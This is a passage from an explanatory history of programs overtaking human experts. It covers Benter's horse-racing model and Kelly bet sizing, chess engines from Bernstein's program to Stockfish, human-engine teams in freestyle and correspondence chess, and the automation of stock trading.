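| About 48 tipsters | 0.1014 | 0.1239 |
| Nine-factor model | 0.1016 | 0.1327 |

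On their own, the tipsters and the model predicted winners almost equally well. But adding the model to the betting public's odds raised the fit by 0.0090, 45 times as much as the 0.0002 gained by adding the tipsters. The odds already reflected nearly everything the tipsters knew.

There are two likely reasons. Bettors read the newspapers, so a tip shortens the horse's odds. Tipsters and bettors also study the same published form and probably make similar mistakes in weighing it. The test cannot distinguish between them. As in Hong Kong, American track odds reflected almost everything in professional handicappers' published forecasts.

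This is the best evidence from the racetrack that a model had overtaken experts at something that mattered. It is more informative than Benter's winnings, which could in principle owe something to luck or careful betting. The comparison also helped the tipsters by pooling dozens of them, since pooling had made even Goldberg's psychologists noticeably more accurate. However, Benter supplied both the data and the calculation, and newspaper tipsters are not the strongest human opponents a model could face. A professional gambler with good contacts who published nothing might have known things that the odds did not reflect. Nobody publicly tested such gamblers, so racing has no clear date for a first win like Deep Blue's in chess.

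### How much to bet

A bettor with better probabilities than the crowd can still go broke by betting too much. Benter used a rule that the physicist John Kelly had worked out in the 1950s for a gambler who receives good but imperfect tips. It maximises the long-run growth rate of the bankroll. If a winning bet pays *b* dollars of profit per dollar staked, and the chance of winning is *p*, the share of the bankroll to bet is

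*f* = (*bp* − (1 − *p*)) / *b*.

The top of the fraction is the edge per dollar bet. Bloomberg Businessweek gives the example of a horse that pays 4 to 1 and has a one-in-three chance of winning. The edge is 4 × ⅓ − ⅔, or 67 cents per dollar. Dividing by 4 gives one sixth, so a gambler with $600 should bet $100.

Suppose a gambler makes three such bets and wins one, which is the average result. Staking a sixth of the bankroll each time multiplies it by 5/3 once and by 5/6 twice, turning $600 into $694. Staking half each time multiplies it by 3 once and by ½ twice, turning $600 into $450. The order of the win and the losses makes no difference.

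The rule gives the right stake only if the probability is right. If the horse's true chance is one in four, the bet is still favourable, since it breaks even at one in five, but the right stake is only a sixteenth of the bankroll. A gambler who believes the chance is one in three and keeps staking a sixth will slowly lose money on favourable bets. After one win and three losses, $600 becomes $579. The second stage mattered to Benter largely because it reduced the model's overconfident estimates before they led to oversized bets. Overbetting probably also helps explain why Bolton and Chapman lost money with a growth-maximising strategy of this type.

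Kelly's reasoning also converts Benter's fit figures into rates of bankroll growth. If every race had ten runners, as before, and the track took no cut, a bettor who spread the whole bankroll over the horses in proportion to the combined probabilities would have increased it by about 4% per race. In the tipster test, the nine-factor model would have added about 2% per race, and the tipsters 0.05%. But the Jockey Club took 17%, so betting on every horse would have lost heavily. A real bettor had to skip most bets and back only horses for which the combined estimate was far enough above the crowd's.

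### The work that people still did

In the first season, Benter's program sometimes produced bizarre predictions, and Woods, who had spent a year longer studying Hong Kong racing, corrected them. The team still lost most of its money that season. Later, human judgment went into the program's inputs instead. Bob Moore, a New Zealander who worked with the syndicates, watched videos of past races for horses that should have won but had been bumped or blocked. Computers of that period could not have detected this, and the official results showed only a poor finish. His notes let the model allow for bad luck. As with the doctors' biopsy ratings, a person supplied the observations and a formula combined them.

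People also chose which factors to try, and they placed the bets. Benter's callers read wagers over the telephone at eight a minute until the Jockey Club let him connect his computers directly to its system. After the suspension in 1997, he and teams of runners printed stacks of betting slips in hotel rooms and fed them into machines in nearby betting shops until the race started. This method was slow and exposed them to robbery, but it was almost as profitable as before.

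In November 2001 Benter bet HK$1.6 million on a jackpot that required picking the first three horses in each of three races. His program chose 51,381 of more than ten million combinations, and one of them won about $16 million, though a single jackpot is weak evidence of skill. Benter said he left the prize unclaimed so that it would go to charity, but Woods never believed him. Later that year the club lifted its telephone ban, and Benter moved back to Pittsburgh and went on betting.

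Benter also spent three summers in the early 1990s on a model for baseball, but only broke even. By the late 1990s, rival computer teams were cutting into profits in Hong Kong, and he expanded into American racing, where computer-assisted wagering (CAW) teams later became a large presence.

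## Chess engines pass the world champion, 1957 to 2006

Chess programs played in public, so their rise is easier to date than that of the racing syndicates' best models, which were kept secret. It took far longer than the first researchers expected. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, told a conference in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition." The forecast was one of four in the address, which he wrote with Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

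At about that time Alex Bernstein's program, running on an IBM mainframe, became the first that could play a complete game. It probably played like a beginner. Its rating is usually estimated at about 800, a figure AI Impacts traced to an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1967, when the ten years ran out, a program called MacHack had just become the first to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts its rating at around 1500, the level of an average club player.

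John McCarthy, another pioneer, made a more modest forecast in August 1968. At a party in Edinburgh, he lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet, as Levy recalls in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982). Levy was earning £895 a year, according to Ginger_GM in *The History of Computer Chess*.

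The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978, against a program called Chess 4.7. Levy drew the first game and won the next two. In the fourth he tried a risky opening to get the program away from its stored moves, and lost. He won the fifth, and the program's team conceded the sixth. Levy had won his bet, but in 1989 a machine called Deep Thought beat him 4–0, 21 years after McCarthy had bet that a program would do so within ten. Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years took 40 years to come true.

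### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or *engine*, looks ahead to the positions it can reach and scores them, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The engine adjusts the pieces' total value for features such as an exposed king or a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way. For most of the history of computer chess, the score was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, much like the formulas that beat the clinicians.

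The score alone is unreliable in the middle of a series of captures. Just after a queen takes a pawn, the score includes the gain of the pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The engine therefore examines the possible replies, its own answers to them, and so on. Each move by one player is a *ply*. The engine assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine, and that it will choose its own best move in return. It then works back from the last positions to the present one to find a value for every move it could make now.

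A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the number of positions grows very quickly with search depth. With 36 moves per position, a search six plies deep ends in 36⁶ positions, or about 2.2 billion. Most of them cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it three pawns ahead even after the best reply. If the first reply it tries against move B leaves it only two pawns ahead, it can drop B without checking the other replies, because the opponent can always choose that reply and make B worse than A.

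This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the full search would. If the engine tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the full number of positions, here tens of thousands instead of billions. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 36. Programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first.

Later engines reduced the factor to below two with shortcuts that can go wrong. One is to search a move less deeply if it looked poor in an earlier, shallower search. Another is to stop searching a line if the opponent would still be losing after moving twice in a row. Engines also search further than usual when a position is full of captures and checks, continuing until it settles down.

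### What faster computers were worth

The amount of computation each extra ply requires explains why ratings rose steadily as computers got faster. In an experiment in the early 1980s, copies of Belle, one of the strongest programs of the time, played each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points, though a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven plies. If each ply multiplies the work by 6, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, of a ply, which raises the rating by about 77 points. Computer speeds kept doubling, and each doubling added a similar number of points.

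The historical record gives nearly the same figure. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's engineers assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling, when they planned the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov.

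Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. That probably overstates hardware's role, because software improved over the same decades and a correlation can't easily separate the two. Running old software on new machines is more informative. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with two versions of the engine Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster between those years, and that extra speed gave the old version 189 points, or 63 per doubling. The new version was 379 points stronger on a list that compares many engines, and 631 points stronger in the developers' own tests of one version against another. Hardware therefore accounted for between 30% and 50% of the gain. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* also attributes about half of the progress over four decades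 to hardware, while warning that the estimates are very noisy.

Doubling an engine's speed adds far fewer rating points when the engine is already fast. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, while repeatedly halving its computing time. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last lowered it by 335, from 2238 to 1903. Slowed to the speed of a home computer from 1997, the engine still played at about Kasparov's level, which PC programs did not reach until about 2006. It seems, then, that for about a decade ordinary computers were fast enough to match the world champion but lacked a good enough program. This estimate is rough because it depends on matching processors to years, and an earlier version of the experiment put the gap closer to 15 years.

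### From the first grandmaster to Kasparov

Programs first earned ratings above 2200, the level of a master, in the early 1980s. Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference still disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1988 Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Bent Larsen and became the first machine to defeat a grandmaster in tournament play. It earned a rating of 2552 but lost 2–0 to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1989.

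Two groups at Carnegie Mellon then disagreed about whether searching deeper would be enough. Hans Berliner, whose backgammon program had beaten Villa, had also built a chess machine, HiTech. He and his colleagues concluded in 1990, from experiments in which programs played themselves, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought calculated that searching 14 or 15 plies, and much further in critical lines, would give a rating of 3400. Several of them moved to IBM to build such a machine.

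*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a first version of the machine with 216 specially designed chess chips. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996, after being level at 2–2. The version built for the 1997 rematch had 480 chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could search every line (apart from those alpha-beta safely discards) to about 12 plies, and some forcing lines to as many as 40.

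However, the team was satisfied with the search after the first match, and spent most of the time between the matches on the scoring function. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, adding many of the new ones in response to mistakes the machine had made against Kasparov and Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who advised them. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½.

### Why one match was not enough

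This was a computer's first win over a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, but a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of which player was stronger. If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been equally strong and had drawn half their games on average, Deep Blue would still have had a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. IBM then retired the machine, so no more games could be played.

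The quality of the moves doesn't settle which side was stronger either. Regan estimated how well each side played by comparing its moves with those chosen by a much stronger engine from 2008. This put Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850 and Kasparov's at 2585, far below his usual standard. But the margins of error are about 200 points or more, and a measure based on an engine's choices may favour other engines. The same method also rates Deep Blue about 300 points above Kasparov in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won easily.

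Later matches are better evidence. The table gives the scores Regan lists for the main ones. The last column shows how often a program would score at least that well by luck if the sides were equal and half the games were drawn.

| Year | Program | Human opponents | Program's score | Chance if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2–4 | 93% |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½–2½ | 39% |
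| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 60% |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3–3 | 61% |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2–2 | 64% |
| 2004 | Three programs | Team in Bilbao | 8½–3½ | 3% |
| 2005 | Three programs | Team in Bilbao | 8–4 | 8% |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½–½ | 0.3% |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4–2 | 19% |

Over the three matches of 2002 and 2003, the programs drew level with Kasparov and Kramnik, scoring 9 points out of 18. An analyst quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess* described "an unprecedented state of dynamic balance" during this period and was not convinced that the computers would pull ahead. This was a reasonable reading of the results, but it was out of date within about two years.

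From 2004 to 2006 the programs scored 26 out of 36 points. Equally matched players would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries.

The 2006 match is the most famous of these but, taken alone, one of the weaker pieces of evidence. Kramnik, the world champion, overlooked a checkmate on the next move in the second game. ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* points out that he could have forced a draw. With that draw he would have lost the match by one point, as Kasparov did in 1997. But he won none of the six games, and the Washington Times (2006) reported that humanity "already has resigned itself" to the machines' clear edge.

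### Dating the lead

The ratings crossed at about the same time. In 2006 Rybka, a program written by the chess master Vasik Rajlich, reached 2902 on the Swedish list, passing Kasparov's 2851. But the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and Regan points out that the notable matches between people and computers over 40 years add up to only a few hundred games, far too few to align the two scales. A rating gap can also depend heavily on who is playing whom. Stockfish, for example, gained 379 points on one list and 631 in its developers' tests.

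The match results allow a rough check using only human ratings. The programs scored 26 out of 36, which corresponds to a lead of about 166 points. If their human opponents had an average rating of around 2700, the programs were playing at about 2870, close to Rybka's figure and just above Kasparov's best. This estimate mixes several programs and could easily be off by 100 points. A routine lead therefore probably began in 2005, give or take a year.

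It took about 49 years to get from Bernstein's program to Rybka. Programs spent the first 31 going from beginner's level to a win over a grandmaster, Larsen. Deep Blue beat the champion nine years later, and engines had a routine lead eight or nine years after that. The contest at the top was therefore decided within 17 or 18 years of Larsen's loss.

Progress does not appear to have accelerated near the end. Programs gained about 2,100 points between the early rating of 800 and Rybka's 2902, and only 350 of those points lay between Deep Thought and Rybka. The last stage was short because the best human players have similar ratings. By these figures, programs gained fewer points per year after 1988 than before, though the early ratings are too doubtful to be sure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the top rating on the Swedish list rose at a nearly constant rate from 1984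 to 2018. The largest departure from the trend was a jump in 2008, when the list's testers added faster computers and a new version of Rybka at the same time.

### Engines since 2006

In 2009, Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against human players.

The next change came in 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which scored positions with a neural network instead of features written by people. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It relied more on judging positions well than on searching many of them, and it beat Stockfish in a well-known match. AI Impacts reads its rating as just under 3500, from a small chart with unclear labels.

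Conventional engines were still improving, and by January 2020 Stockfish was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost. Its developers then adopted the new idea. Stockfish 12, released later that year, combined the engine's fast search with a small neural network and gained about 130 points, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In 2024 the developers removed the last of the handwritten scoring function, so the best engine no longer used grandmaster knowledge of the kind Deep Blue's team had spent a year building into its chips.

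Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version. Pohl (2026), who runs a list of engine ratings, rates it at 3905. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in 2014. The difference between the two numbers is meaningless, and Pohl calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, to discourage the comparison. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at only 3665, mostly because each list sets its own starting point. Stockfish's developers made a more concrete comparison in 2020, estimating that their engine could play the human champion on level terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

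Engine ratings are now rising more slowly at long time limits than at short ones. Between September 2020 and January 2026, Stockfish gained 227 points at the fastest time limit in the Computer Chess Index and 135 at the slowest. Draws may eventually stop the rise. As Regan explains, if an engine can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated more than a fixed distance above it. An engine that drew one game in five against perfect play and lost the rest would score 10%, which would put perfect play only about 380 points above it.

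## People and engines playing together, 1998 to 2026

A program that beats every person can still have faults that a person could correct, as Robertie thought the third version of TD-Gammon did. Chess players started testing this soon after Deep Blue's victory. In 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running an engine beside him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the draw to the engines, which caught tactical errors for both players and so cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

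### The amateurs who won in 2005

Between 2005 and 2008 a company in Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, where entrants could use any engines, computers or human helpers. The first included two Hydra entries, using the machine that easily beat Michael Adams the same year. Both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of about 1700 and 1400, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2½–1½ against a Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

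Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and mainly two engines, Fritz and Shredder. For each move they usually picked at most three candidates, based on experience or agreement between the engines. Each partner then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' scores for anything promising. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. In their win against Dobrov they aimed for an opening Stephen had tried in hundreds of games against engines. On move 23 nearly every engine favoured a quiet pawn move, but Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, to drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square.

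Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was superior to a strong computer alone and even to "a strong human + machine + inferior process."

One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the same team's later record doesn't support it. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports the results of the qualifier for the sixth event, two years later. The 2005 winners' entry scored 4 out of 8 and came 54th of 112. The engine Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, came first. Five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone, but so were about half of all the entrants, so engines alone and human-led teams qualified at about the same rate. Eight games are too few to judge any one entry, and rivals had had two years to copy the winners' process, but by 2007 a good process was at least no guarantee of success.

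### What Regan's data can and cannot show

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. He compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines in computer-only events of the same years. A performance is one entrant's moves in one event or part of a long match. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to analyse every position. If the two groups had played equally well, each should have had about half of the best performances.

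One measure was how often an entrant played Stockfish's first choice. The freestyle entrants took 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100 on this measure. The other measure was average error, meaning how much worse an entrant's moves were than Stockfish's best, in pawns per move. The freestyle entrants took slightly less than half of the top places on that one. The result was similar when Regan gave errors less weight in positions where one side was already well ahead.

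The two measures can easily disagree. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 60 of 100 moves and gives up 0.1 pawns on each of the other 40, for an average error of 0.04 pawns. An engine that matches Stockfish on only 55 moves, but gives up 0.08 pawns on each of the other 45, has a lower average error of 0.036 pawns.

Agreement is the weaker measure of quality, because it counts a blunder and a nearly equal alternative as the same miss. It may also overstate how well the teams played. A team that consults several engines will often choose the move that most of them rank first, and another engine will probably rank it first too, whether or not it is best. Regan had worried about a similar problem in an earlier version of the study, which used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves, because many of the teams had been playing with older versions of Rybka.

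Average error is also biased, because it treats Stockfish's evaluations as correct. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, so some of the "errors" may have been better than the moves it chose. Regan argues that a quick analysis is still sensitive to the overall quality of play. The data also put the teams at a disadvantage because the freestyle group included the engines that had entered alone, and because the computer-only matches with the lowest errors gave each engine 120 minutes for its first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had between 70 and 110.

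So the teams of 2005 to 2008 probably played at least as well as engines alone, though any advantage was smaller than 85 places out of 100 suggests. Kasparov's lesson remains untested, because the comparison doesn't separate amateurs from grandmasters or good processes from bad ones.

### How the human share shrank

In *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (2010), a reply to Kasparov's essay, Chow wrote that the amateurs had won two years before Rybka came to dominate computer chess, and that the amount a person could contribute "keeps shrinking." The economist Tyler Cowen, who had held up these teams as a model for future work, listed the remaining human contributions in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). A person could point the engine towards the right lines, manage its clock, and prepare traps for an opponent's stored openings. Most usefully, a person could notice where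 two engines disagreed and have both analyse the position further. As engines improved, the first three became harder, and even serious disagreements between engines took longer to find.

A game from 2014 shows how a person could steer an engine by entering moves by hand. Black could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice that gained an advantage only about ten moves later. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that on an ordinary four-core PC, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the check and Stockfish took three. But if someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the sacrifice within about half a minute. The player with Black, who had engines to help him, accepted their initial evaluation that the position was level. After three and a half minutes he traded queens, and the game was drawn.

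People also made slips and took time to operate the engines, so they helped most in slow games. Cowen cited players who thought that by 2013 a person added nothing in games of 90 minutes but still helped in games with a day per move.

Direct results from 2014 suggest that this was slightly too early. In the first 18 rounds of that year's tournament, played at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, human-led teams scored 55.7% against unattended engines, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. However, the teams had White more often, and 20 of their wins came with White. With the colours balanced, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of some 30 rating points, which is half of what Deep Blue's engineers had expected from doubling a machine's speed. Even this small lead is uncertain, because if the two sides were equally strong, the teams would still win at least 24 of 37 decisive games about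 one time in 20. A private engine on especially powerful hardware won four games against the teams, lost four and drew 22.

Three years later the teams' lead had gone. An engine called Zor won a similar tournament in 2017, according to Mind Matters (2018). *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant, Ozymandias (2017), lists Zor with 11½ points after 20 rounds and the best teams with 11. Because the margin was small and Zor had met some weak opponents, this is better evidence of a tie than of an engine's superiority. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, still thought that a team played better than an engine, but so slightly that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength." Another participant, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that most wins had come from faulty stored openings or weak opponents, and that a slip of the mouse now mattered more than the engines' play.

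At tournament speeds, human help stopped being useful between about 2014 and 2017, roughly ten years after engines took a routine lead. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who also thought this gap lasted barely a decade in chess, and a year at most in the board game Go. A "centaur" is a team of a person and an engine.

### The last stronghold

Human help lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one earlier game, a book and the engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless because Black could block it, and found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame. The engines couldn't look far enough ahead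 to tell the two endgames apart. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new twelfth move that seemed, in a shallow search, to lose a piece.

By the time of Edwards's championship final, which began around 2020, this had become very hard. He finished with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent push a pawn one square. Forcing the next push would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he had to give up the plan. He blamed the new engines that used neural networks.

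The next final, the 33rd, ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 ended in draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The other ten were awarded as wins to opponents of A. S. Dronov, a former champion, after he died suddenly, and those ten players shared the title. The remaining six players had drawn all their games, including those against Dronov, and missed out. Across many correspondence events, about 98% of games are now draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

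The result of that final doesn't show whether the people in it contributed anything. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two sides that never make a serious mistake will always draw, whether people or engines choose the moves. A person could therefore improve on an engine's good move without changing the result. The final also included no engines playing without people for comparison. Organisers have started looking for finer measures. In November 2025 thirteen strong players began a tournament that splits the four points for a draw 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if material is even.

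The second reading affects the date less than it seems to, because human help stops being useful once it can no longer change results. By that measure, human help stopped being useful in correspondence chess in the early 2020s, about 15 years or more after engines began routinely beating human experts. It is still unclear whether a person could help an engine in positions that are harder to draw than the normal starting one.

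### What became of the players

Professionals began training with engines, though they aren't allowed to use them during games. TechSpot reports that top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that engines have checked. This preparation made it harder to win. All 12 slow games of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws, and faster games decided the title. After defending it again in 2021, Carlsen declined to play another championship match. He put more effort into fast chess, where preparation counts for less and players make more mistakes.

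Younger players responded differently, sometimes choosing slightly worse moves that few people have studied, because opponents have memorised the ones engines rate highest. At the 2024 tournament to select a title challenger, the 18-year-old Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa answered a famous opening with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. The commentator, Peter Leko, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his replies during the game, and lost.

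Some players now avoid known openings entirely by shuffling the pieces' starting positions. This format is called Freestyle Chess but is unrelated to the computer-assisted tournaments of the same name. Carlsen won its first official world championship in February 2026. The prizes totaled $300,000 (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*), compared with $20,000 at each of the human-engine tournaments of 2014 and 2017.

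How much engines improved people's play is less clear. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players in *Computers and chess masters*. The quality of the players' moves rose fairly steadily over four decades, at all ages. Only the youngest top players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong PC engines and the internet spread. Neural-network engines had made no significant difference by the time of the study. Engines may have contributed to the steady rise, but so may better books, databases and competition.

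Engines made it easier to learn chess. Kasparov noted that children could practise at home against very strong opponents without first finding a professional coach. Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster, set at 15 in 1958, stood until 1991. By 2010 players had beaten Fischer's age about twenty more times, and the record holder had earned the title at 12. If anyone in chess lost work to engines, it may have been the trainers of beginners, though Kasparov gives no figures.

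### Why people still watch people

In November 2018, engines stronger than Carlsen and Caruana were competing online, but The New Atlantis notes that the chess world was watching the two men's match in London. Amateurs have also kept playing. FIDE (2025) reported that a 24-hour online event in 2025 drew 20,078 players and 85,252 games, and Stafford describes a large rise in the number of younger players, especially girls and young women.

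This is partly because engines made human games easier to follow. A spectator who can't judge a position can see the engine's score change when a grandmaster errs. Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution (2023) that without these scores chess had little suspense for most viewers. The internet would probably have helped chess even without engines, by giving everyone opponents at any hour.

The main reason, though, is probably that spectators want a contest between people, and the rules keep engines out. Correspondence chess, which allows engines, offers a rough comparison. Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th world final, which started with 15, and proposed delaying the 35th for the same reason. Some demand survives even there, since entries to the federation's tournaments for earning titles rose by 6% in 2024, to 1,086.

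## Finance changes one task at a time, 1980s to 2026

Finance consists of many jobs, so a single rating can't track programs' progress over decades as it can in chess. One person decides which stocks a fund should own, another works out how to buy a million shares without driving up the price, and a third stands ready to sell them. Programs took over most of the last two jobs between the 1990s and about 2010. Their lead over professionals at choosing stocks was small or doubtful well into the 2010s, and human stock pickers lost most of their business to funds that make no predictions.

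### Executing trades and quoting prices

In the 1980s, a broker with an order for a stock listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) walked to the post where a "specialist" handled that stock, then shouted. Bernard McSherry, who started there around 1985, recalled competing with 30 or 40 others in the crowd, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010).

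The specialist was a kind of market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. Suppose a market maker will buy a stock at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02. If a buyer and a seller both arrive before the price moves, the market maker earns 2 cents a share. But if news makes the stock worth $20.10 before the market maker updates its quote, someone faster will buy at $20.02. The market maker then loses 8 cents a share, as much as it earns from four ordinary pairs of trades. The job requires some judgment about what a stock is worth, but above all it requires changing quotes quickly, which a program can do for thousands of stocks at once.

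The technology for automated trading was ready long before the NYSE adopted it. Stocks listed on Nasdaq, its electronic rival, had been trading automatically since the 1990s, while trading in NYSE stocks remained mostly manual until October 2006, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The SEC regulates American stock markets, and its rules had helped preserve the NYSE's trading floor. They generally barred other markets from trading at a worse price than the one displayed at the NYSE, even though a manual quote took time to trade against. In 2005 the SEC removed this protection for manual quotes.

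The floor then lost its position within about three years. Between January 2005 and October 2009, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%, and the average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. The average trade in these stocks shrank from 724 shares to 268, partly because programs had also taken over splitting up large orders. Buying 100,000 shares at once will push up the price, so a program can break the order into a few hundred pieces and spread them over the day and across several markets.

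High-frequency trading firms became the new market makers. Their programs hold stocks very briefly and send and cancel orders within microseconds. Deutsche Bank Research's *High-Frequency Trading* (2016) puts their share of US stock trading at 20% in 2005, 60% in 2009 and 50% in 2014. In Europe, their share rose from almost nothing in 2005 to about 40% in 2010, then fell to 35%. Large investors' own orders changed more slowly. The TRADE's *E-trading platforms experienced increased share of US equity trading volume in 2023* reports that only 44% of their US stock orders went through electronic channels in 2023, including 37% through algorithms or programs that choose where to send an order.

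About 3,000 people worked on the NYSE floor around 2000, and 1,500 in 2010. Goldman Sachs's New York desk for trading US stocks on clients' orders went from 600 traders in 2000 to two in early 2017, according to MIT Technology Review (2017), though Business Insider put the later number at "fewer than 10". If the 200 computer engineers who supported the automated trading are included, the number of people fell by about two-thirds.

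People still had a role in emergencies. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped 700 points in minutes. The NYSE paused automatic execution of trades and had floor traders step in. Prices there did not fall as far as on Nasdaq, where shares of some established companies briefly sold for a penny. This looks like a case of Meehl's broken leg, in which a person notices a problem that the program can't detect. However, some experts told the Los Angeles Times that the NYSE's slowdown may have made the crash worse elsewhere. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

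### Betting that two prices will converge

Programs also began to trade on their own predictions, starting with those about the next few days or weeks. In the simplest method, the pairs trade, a computer looks for two stocks whose prices have moved closely together, such as those of two similar banks, and waits for the prices to diverge.

Suppose two stocks both start at 100, and the gap between them has typically been about 2. One day stock A is at 106 and stock B at 101. The trader sells $10,000 of A short, which means borrowing the shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less, and buys $10,000 of B. If the two meet at 103, the trader gains $283 on A and $198 on B, for a total of $481 before costs. If the whole market also falls by 10%, so that they meet at 92.7, the trader loses $822 on B but gains $1,255 on A, for a total of $433. The trader needs no opinion about the market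 or the quality of either company. The risk is that the gap widens. If A rises to 111 and B stays at 101, the trader is down $472.

Nunzio Tartaglia's group at Morgan Stanley, for which he had recruited physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, used pairs trading in the mid-1980s. The group reportedly made $50 million in 1987 but broke up in 1989 after a couple of bad years. *Pairs Trading* (Gatev, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst, 2006) later tested a simple version of the strategy on daily prices from 1962 to 2002. It earned up to 11% a year above the cost of funding, and its profits typically exceeded cautious estimates of trading costs. The test was a simulation, but the rule was so simple that expert judgment can explain little of the profit.

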